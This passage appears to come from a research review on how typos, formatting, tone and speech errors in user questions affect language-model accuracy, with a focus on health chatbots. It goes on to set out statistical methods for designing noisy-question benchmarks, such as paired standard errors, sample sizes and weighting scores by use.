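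Real prompts can also be much longer than test questions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares 1,024 prompts from WildBench, a test built from real chats, with the 80 in MT-Bench, an older test. The WildBench prompts average 499 tokens and the MT-Bench prompts 92. A longer prompt gives the model more context for working out a misspelled word, but it can contain more irrelevant detail.

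Typing errors are probably less common than missing detail. A 2004 study estimated that roughly 14% of health searches contained a typing error. At that rate, a five-point accuracy drop on misspelled questions would lower average accuracy over all questions by only 0.7 points. The estimate is old and covers search engines, so it isn't directly comparable with the WildChat figures.

Data from logs can also leave out noisy questions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It first excluded those that ChatGPT had refused immediately, generally because of invalid input, and those too ambiguous to categorise. That makes sense for studying conversations, but it removes some of the noisiest questions.

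A log also has no answer key. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *What Users Leave Unsaid* by collecting 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities and pairing each with a rewrite that spelled out the missing details. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 50% on the original questions. Models did worse on the originals with web search than on the rewrites without it, so searching didn't make up for the missing details.

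The rewrites contain more information than the originals, so the difference in performance between them measures how much the missing details help, not how brittle the systems are. The 653 questions were also filtered from 86,000 candidates, so they can't show how often people leave out something essential.

### Health questions altered by a program

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a program to misspell words in health-related text, replace them with words that sound alike, or delete them, at three levels of severity. They tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT (a version of BERT for medical text) on judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease and answering questions about medical notes. BlueBERT did only the first two tasks.

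The table counts the results for each kind of error. "Stable" means that the score fell by less than 5% of its original value.

| Error | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled words | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Joshi and colleagues report that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases (56%). They count most tests three or four times, once for each scoring method. In the table, which counts each test once, the share is also 56% (40 of 72).

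Deleting words did the most harm, but it may have removed information that the models needed. In the researchers' example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) and "quality of life" loses the words "icterus" and "life". A reader can guess "life" but not "icterus". A patient who forgets to mention a symptom, however, still writes complete sentences, so the question has no visible gap for the model to ask about.

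Some of the improvements are also misleading. One model classified an abstract on gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key had it under digestive diseases. When the program garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the most important word in the abstract, the model switched to digestive diseases and gained a point.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used text closer to what patients write. They took 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's message and a summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each in nine ways and gave the altered versions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Another copy of Llama 3 then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or use some other clinical resource.

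To allow for chance, the researchers ran each version three times and subtracted the changes that also occurred between runs of the unaltered message. The table gives the remaining effect on home-care advice, in percentage points. The last column covers patients whom clinicians thought needed more care.

| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
| --- | --- | --- |
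| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The lower-case result is the clearest evidence of brittleness, since putting a message in lower case doesn't change the medical facts in it. Colourful language had the largest effect, but that effect is harder to interpret because the language model that rewrote the messages made the cancer ones about 15% longer, and a doctor might also respond differently to a patient who sounds more distressed.

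Typing errors changed the advice about as often as most of the other alterations, but caused the fewest wrongful switches to recommending home care. A developer who tested only misspellings would therefore underestimate the danger from harmless-looking changes in style. Similarly, Otmakhova and colleagues found that across six language tasks, fluent changes in grammar and style generally reduced models' performance more than corrupted text did.

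Overall agreement with the clinicians hardly changed, so an average score would have hidden these errors, as it hid the flipped answers that Zhang and colleagues caused with made-up words. With extra spaces in the text, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations, using 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exams. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6% in conversation and 7.5% when the models read the same cases as a single text. Conversation therefore added almost nothing to the loss, although the researchers conclude that it makes the problem worse. All seven changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, whether they swapped the patient's gender or removed the capital letters, so some other difference between the altered and unaltered runs may explain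 part of the loss.

### What people tell a chatbot and what they do with the reply

Bean and colleagues, at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios to work through as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. One group of participants used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

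| Result (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

In their final answers, participants in all three groups using a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Each group using a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

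The middle row of the table helps show where the failure occurred. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 points less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. Participants then named one in their answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in conversation. Models that understood noisy questions better could recover some of the first loss but none of the second.

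These two losses are somewhat exaggerated. A response counted as correct if it included just one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model answering alone could list more, which gave it more chances to be right. Choosing the level of care is a fairer comparison because people and models both picked one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, at least 12 points better than the people who used them.

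The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

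Two other participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all caused in their scenario by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as a case of similar messages getting opposite advice, but only one participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of such bleeding. The omission partly explains the different advice, but the model also failed, because the other symptoms were serious enough to call for a follow-up question.

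Users can also correct a system's mistakes during a conversation. One participant with the kidney-stone scenario corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion. A test that scores only the first reply would count this conversation as a failure. Bean and colleagues don't report how often participants rephrased a question after a poor answer, or how often it helped.

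Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. They first scored the models on 236 questions that mentioned the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a question set based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a condition while its users scored below 20%. But some conditions had very few questions (only six for tinnitus), so chance alone would have weakened any relationship.

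They then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people's results varied much more. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship with the human ones. The simulation showed that models do worse in conversation than when given the full scenario, but not how much worse or in which cases.

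The participants were not ill. They had a written description of the symptoms, which a real patient lacks, but they couldn't feel them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones, which the study didn't test, may be better at asking for missing facts.

### Natural changes compared with synthetic ones

Joshi et al. and Gourabathina et al. used programs to make their changes, so how well their results apply to real users depends on how closely synthetic noise matches natural noise. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. NoiseQA's four models ranked in the same order on synthetic and natural noise, and people judged most of MulTypo's English errors natural. Neither result shows that the two kinds of noise make a model fail on the same questions.

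Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, tested natural changes to passages on a large scale. They looked up SQuAD's paragraphs in Wikipedia's edit history, replaced each with a version that an editor had later revised, and kept those that still contained the answers. They didn't add noise to the questions, so the study isn't evidence about how people type or ask them.

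Ordinary edits lowered the overall F1 scores of sixteen models from the BERT family by at most 1.5%. The study's headline figure, a loss of up to 28%, comes from two challenge sets built from questions that these older models had failed after an edit, so the sets are harder than a set of ordinary edits would be. Falcon-7B fell from 32.8% to 23.5%, so the 28% is also a share of a low starting score. According to *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other.

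The two versions give different results for DROP, a test that requires arithmetic and counting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 43% of its score in the earlier version and 10% in the published one, so the earlier figures for that test are best ignored.

Three people checked 210 of the edited passages on which at least one BERT-family model had gone from right to wrong, and found that a person could still answer 86% of the questions. Whether the edit touched the sentence with the answer mattered more than the type or size of the edit, neither of which predicted failure well. That sentence was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right.

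Some of a model's clean score may also come from having read the passage before. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the same researchers found that eight language models did worse as edited passages differed more from the text the models had seen in training.

Synthetic noise was still useful for training, even though it doesn't look much like natural variation. When Wu and colleagues retrained BERT-family models on synthetic errors, the models handled real edits better than before, and sometimes better than after training on real edits.

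### Which failures need people in the test

An altered benchmark can isolate the effect of misspellings, formatting or tone. Gourabathina and colleagues could attribute a change in advice to lower-case letters because they could compare it with the advice given for the same message with its capitals. In Bean and colleagues' study, no two conversations were alike, so nobody can tell how many wrong answers came from typing errors.

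The cheaper method is also easier to repeat. Gourabathina and colleagues estimate that their experiments take less than eight days on three graphics processors, so a developer could rerun them after every update. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. Money was probably not the main obstacle to repeating their study, since the participants cost about £2,900 in total, at £2.25 each, though the study also needed seven doctors.

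A benchmark can partly test how a model handles omitted facts. The builder can remove a symptom from a medical question, have doctors decide the best reply to the new question, and check whether the model asks for the missing fact. But the builder has to choose which symptom to remove. Only real users can show which symptoms people leave out, and the simulated patients were a poor substitute for them.

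Testing with people is also the only way to learn what happens after the first reply, including whether users answer a follow-up question, rephrase after a poor answer, recognise the right suggestion among several, or act on it. With a medical chatbot, whether someone gets the right care depends on these steps, and at least half of the loss of accuracy in naming conditions occurred there.

The two methods can share material. Bean and colleagues have released their conversations, so a developer could give the participants' first messages to a new model and compare its replies with the doctors' answers. Those messages contain natural omissions and typing errors, and reusing them takes little work. This works only for first messages, because the participants wrote their later ones in response to an older model.

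## How should a noisy-question test be designed?

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Both faults are serious in a test of noisy questions, because noise often lowers scores by only a few points and the test is meant to imitate real use. The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that need audio, so it doesn't cover speech tests.

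### Finding out who asks, and through what interface

The builder should first find out who will use the system and how they will enter their questions. A test for a bank's telephone assistant needs recordings in the customers' accents, while a test for a search box on a phone needs the errors people make on a small touchscreen. Ravichander and colleagues point out that errors may differ between keyboard layouts, and between physical keyboards and swipe typing. People may also word their questions differently for each interface. Ravichander and colleagues suggest involving prospective users in the design.

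This step should produce a rough estimate of the share of questions that come from each interface and group of users. The builder needs these shares to decide how many questions to collect from each group and later to weight the scores. Without them, the builder may be tempted to use whatever data is at hand, as 27.0% of the benchmarks in the review did at least in part. Drawing questions at random within each group avoids this and ensures that small groups have enough questions to score.

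### Collecting natural noise, or matching it

The most realistic questions come from people who want to know the answer, but these questions have no clean version for comparison and often no agreed answer. NoiseQA's retyped and read-aloud questions have a clean version and an agreed answer, but they contain few hesitations or misspelled names.

A builder can get closer to real use by starting with questions as users typed or spoke them. An editor writes a clean version of each question, correcting only the errors, and someone else supplies the answer. The rewriters of the Korean community questions also added missing details, which the editor must not do here. This method keeps real errors in their original context, but every question needs a new answer, and the editor may misjudge what the user meant.

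If natural noise is too expensive to collect in quantity, the builder can collect a small sample and use a program to generate more. The program should match the sample's share of words with an error, share of questions with at least one error, and kinds of error. In NoiseQA's retyped questions, the word error rate was 7.4%, and 51.6% of the questions differed from the original. A program that put errors into 7.4% of words at random would alter about 57% of 11-word questions, which is close to the real share. At the 25% rate that Ravichander and colleagues used for their synthetic set, it would alter 96%.

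Phone typing gives a similar figure. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. Typing studies usually count errors per character. NoiseQA's retyped questions had a character error rate of 1.78%, about a quarter of their word error rate. At the same ratio, errors in 2.3% of characters would mean errors in just under 10% of words. MulTypo's lowest rate of 10% is therefore close to ordinary phone typing, but Brittlebench's 50% is far above it. The volunteers could see the correct spelling, so people writing their own questions may make more errors.

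A high noise rate can still be useful as a stress test, and Ravichander and colleagues treat the rate as a design decision. But the builder has to state whether the test is meant to stress the system or reflect real use, because a drop in performance at a 50% noise rate doesn't show what users experience.

To check the match, the builder can score one model on both the natural sample and the synthetic set. If its score drops by a similar amount on both, the program is probably good enough for comparing similar models. Asking people whether the errors look natural is a weaker check, since errors can look human and still fall on words that matter less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models do better on MulTypo's errors than on cruder ones because their training data contained similar typos. If so, a crude program would exaggerate the harm. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, though,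 because real misspellings from Wikipedia hurt performance more than MulTypo's errors did.

### Altering only what the user controls

The test should add noise to the question, as NoiseQA does, because the user doesn't write the documents or the system's instructions. In a test of retrieval-augmented generation, both the retriever and the language model should receive the noisy question, while the document collection stays clean. An exception is when the user types or pastes in a passage with the question, since that passage may contain errors too.

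The required output format can also distort the result. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. A builder should at least count unreadable replies separately from wrong answers, because noise may affect the two differently.

### Checking that the question still has its answer

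Human annotators should check whether the correct answer is still the same and whether someone who sees only the noisy question can find it. Otmakhova and colleagues used four annotators for each altered item. The annotators checked whether the change was of the intended kind and made sense, and in a separate check they labelled the altered item afresh. The researchers then compared each model's score on the altered items with its score on the original versions of only those items, not the whole original test. The procedure applies directly to question answering, although their tasks were different.

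A small sample can miss a problem as large as the effect under study. If reviewers find no damaged questions in a sample of 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which is more than BERT's drop on NoiseQA's retyped questions. When the expected drop is small, reviewers should check every question that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. They should also check some questions whose result stayed the same, without knowing which group each question belongs to.

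If a speech recogniser turns a question into nonsense, the test builder should still count that question in the score for the whole system, because the user gets no useful answer. The builder should leave it out when measuring the language model's brittleness. Reporting both scores shows how much a better recogniser could improve the system.

### Pairing the clean and noisy versions

Each noisy question should stay linked to its clean version so that the builder can compare the two answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why comparing answers in pairs matters when two models answer the same questions, and the same argument applies when one model answers two versions of each question.

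As an illustration, suppose a model answers 1,190 questions in both versions. With noise, 60 answers turn from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right. The drop is 29/1,190, or 2.4 points. The standard error indicates how far such a figure would typically vary with a different sample of questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, the paired version is almost exactly

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

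where b is the number that turned from right to wrong, c is the number that turned from wrong to right, and n is the number of questions. This gives √(91 − 0.7)/1,190, or 0.80 points. The drop is about three standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

Suppose the builder kept only the two overall scores, both near 70%, and treated the sets as independent. The standard error would be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/1,190), or 1.88 points, so the drop would be only 1.3 standard errors. Most researchers would dismiss it as chance. This calculation overstates the standard error because it allows for one set having harder questions than the other, even though both contain the same questions.

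The paired calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Miller names SQuAD among the tests that break this assumption, since several of its questions share a passage. NoiseQA's 1,190 questions come from only 240 paragraphs. If noise tends to affect questions about the same paragraph in similar ways, the test contains less information than 1,190 independent questions would.

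Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how results within each passage vary together. For single scores on three benchmarks, it was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. In the illustration, a ratio above 1.56 would make the drop smaller than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. The ratio may be smaller for a paired drop, because subtracting the noisy score from the clean one partly cancels out the passage's difficulty.

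Another way to allow for related questions is to resample whole passages many times and see how much the drop varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this automatically. Similarly, when one question has several noisy versions, the builder should resample whole questions with all their versions. Perçin and colleagues made five versions for each kind of noise, which would give 5,950 noisy answers from only 1,190 questions.

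### Varying the amount of noise and combining kinds

Testing at a single noise level can't show whether a system declines gradually or fails suddenly as noise increases. When Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors to prompts for two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at higher levels. A useful minimum is three versions of each question: one clean, one about as noisy as real users' questions, and one much noisier.

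A real question can contain several kinds of noise. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The order of the two changes also affected the result. A builder should therefore apply noise in the order it would arise, with speech recognition errors before translation errors. Testing every pair would waste effort on combinations that no user produces, such as a keyboard slip in a spoken question.

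### Measuring chance variation

Some of the 91 changed answers in the illustration may have changed by chance and not because of the noise. Running the clean questions twice shows how many answers change without any noise. Chance changes affect the drop less, because they should occur about equally in both directions, but they still make the estimate of the drop less precise.

A second clean run also checks the test itself, because any significant "drop" between two clean runs is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind and describes an earlier method that also included changes known to have an effect. The builder of a noise test could include such a change by removing the name each question depends on. If the score barely moves, either the test can't detect serious damage or the model doesn't need to read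 the question.

Repeated runs make small drops easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, which has 164 questions. That difference is 11 points for unpaired single runs, 8 for paired single runs and 2 to 4 for paired results averaged over many runs.

The gain from repeating each question levels off quickly. In an example of Miller's, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

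The builder should test the model at the setting that users get and average over several runs, rather than switch it to its least random mode. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. In the least random mode, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

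### Deciding how many questions to use

The number of questions depends on the smallest drop that would matter. Miller's formula, adapted to clean and noisy versions of the same questions, is

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

where d is the drop and f is the flip rate. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level. With the illustration's flip rate of 7.6%, detecting a drop of 2.4 points takes about 1,000 questions, and detecting a drop of 1 point takes about 6,000. Related questions would raise both numbers.

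Reporting results for separate groups takes more data. If the builder splits 1,190 questions among four groups of users, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 4.5 points or more in each group. For speech, the number of speakers also matters, because a thousand recordings of one person can't show how the system handles other people with the same accent.

A drop that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that a system is robust, because the test may be too small to detect the harm. The builder should decide beforehand what drop would be acceptable, say 2 points, and claim robustness only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. In the illustration, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0 points. The noise probably did some harm, but it's unclear whether the harm is acceptable because the interval includes drops both below and above 2 points.

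Comparing many models or kinds of noise also produces false alarms. Six models make 15 pairs. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tests six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concludes that claims about their ranking need both pairing and such a correction.

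### Reporting and weighting the scores

The report should give the clean score, the noisy score and the paired drop for each kind of noise and each group of users. It should also give the standard error, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the numbers of questions, passages and speakers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend reading a sample of failures to see whether they come from the ability being tested or from something else. They also suggest including their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped.

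The builder can estimate how well a system will serve its users overall by weighting its score on each kind of question by that kind's share of use. The next table shows this for two NoiseQA models, with real F1 scores but invented shares.

| Kind of question | Assumed share | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 50% | 84.66 | 84.42 |
| Typed | 30% | 81.84 | 83.37 |
| Spoken | 20% | 67.13 | 73.61 |
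| Weighted average | 100% | 80.3 | 81.9 |

BERT leads on clean questions, but RoBERTa leads by 1.6 points overall, mostly because it does better on spoken questions. The choice of model hardly depends on the exact share of each question type. If all questions were either clean or spoken, RoBERTa would lead once 4% of them were spoken. When a small change in the shares would reverse the ranking, the builder should report that instead of naming a better model.

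The shares have to describe the same kind of questions as the test set. NoiseQA's typed set includes many questions that people retyped without an error, so its weight should be the share of users' questions that are typed in a similar way, with or without typos. Weighting it by only the share that contain a typo would understate the harm.

A weighted average can also hide a group for whom the system rarely works, so the builder should report the lowest group score too. However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. Suppose ten groups, each with 300 user questions, all have the same true drop, measured with a standard error of 1.6 points. On average, the worst group will appear to lose about 2.5 points more than it really does. Before naming a group as the worst served, the builder should test it again with new questions and, for speech, new speakers.

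### Holding part of the test back

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend keeping some items unpublished and checking whether the source material already appears in training data. For one widely used benchmark, they also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

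The hidden part of a noise test should contain new questions, as well as speakers, typists and kinds of error that don't appear in the public part. If only the questions are new, a model can still learn the patterns of the program that generates the errors.

Reusing a familiar benchmark also exaggerates the drop in score on noisy questions if the model has memorised the clean versions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues prefer new questions, and ask anyone who adapts an existing set to report results on the original too. A noise test already includes results on the original questions, but it can't show whether the model has memorised them unless it also includes questions the model has never seen.

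### One score or a profile?

A single robustness score makes models easy to rank, but it assumes that handling typos, speech and translation is one ability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores that measure the same ability should rise and fall together across models, and their correlations should distinguish that ability from others. For a single robustness score to be justified, models whose scores drop little on questions with typos should also drop little on spoken questions, and performance on clean questions shouldn't fully explain the pattern.

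NoiseQA has too few models to show whether the losses from different kinds of noise go together. Across its four models, the losses from natural typing and speech noise have a correlation of 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. Until a larger set of models shows that the losses go together, it is safer to report a separate score for each kind of noise.

The average weighted by use doesn't need this justification, because it is a forecast for one product, not a measure of an ability. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to a product with different users. A developer can use the average to choose a model and the profile to see what needs fixing. A public leaderboard has no single group of users, so it should publish the profile and let readers apply their own weights.

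### When should a system ask instead of answering?

A system should sometimes ask the user what they meant, for example when the transcript is meaningless, as some in NoiseQA are. Exact match and F1 count a clarifying question as wrong, so they reward guessing. But rewarding every clarifying question would favour a system that never answers the first time.

A fair test needs some noisy questions that people can still understand and some that they can't. For the first kind, the builder counts how often the system asks for clarification unnecessarily. For the second, the builder counts how often it asks and checks whether its question would recover the missing information. If only the team's name is missing, "Which team did you mean?" helps more than "Could you rephrase that?"

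The right balance depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and asking costs a points because it takes the user's time. If the chance of a correct answer is p now and q after the user replies, the system should ask when

(q − p)(1 + c) > a

For example, with q = 0.9 and a = 0.2, the system should ask only when p is below 0.7 if a wrong answer loses no points. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, as it might with a medical question, the system should ask whenever p is below 0.86. The builder has to set these penalties before seeing the results, since different penalties can favour different systems.

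If the system can ask for a missing detail or a repeat, the test also has to supply the user's reply. For typed questions, a person can write a reply in advance for each missing detail. For spoken questions, the test builder can record each speaker asking the question twice and play the second recording when the system asks for a repeat. The second recording then passes through the same speech recogniser and may be misrecognised again, as it might be in real use.

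Simulated users can answer a wider range of clarifying questions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes one who makes typos in about one word in five and an impatient one who may answer a clarifying question with "just guess". Such users are useful for finding systems that ask too many questions or can't handle an unhelpful reply. But simulated patients poorly predicted what people told a medical chatbot, so the builder should compare a sample of simulated replies with those of real users before relying on the scores.
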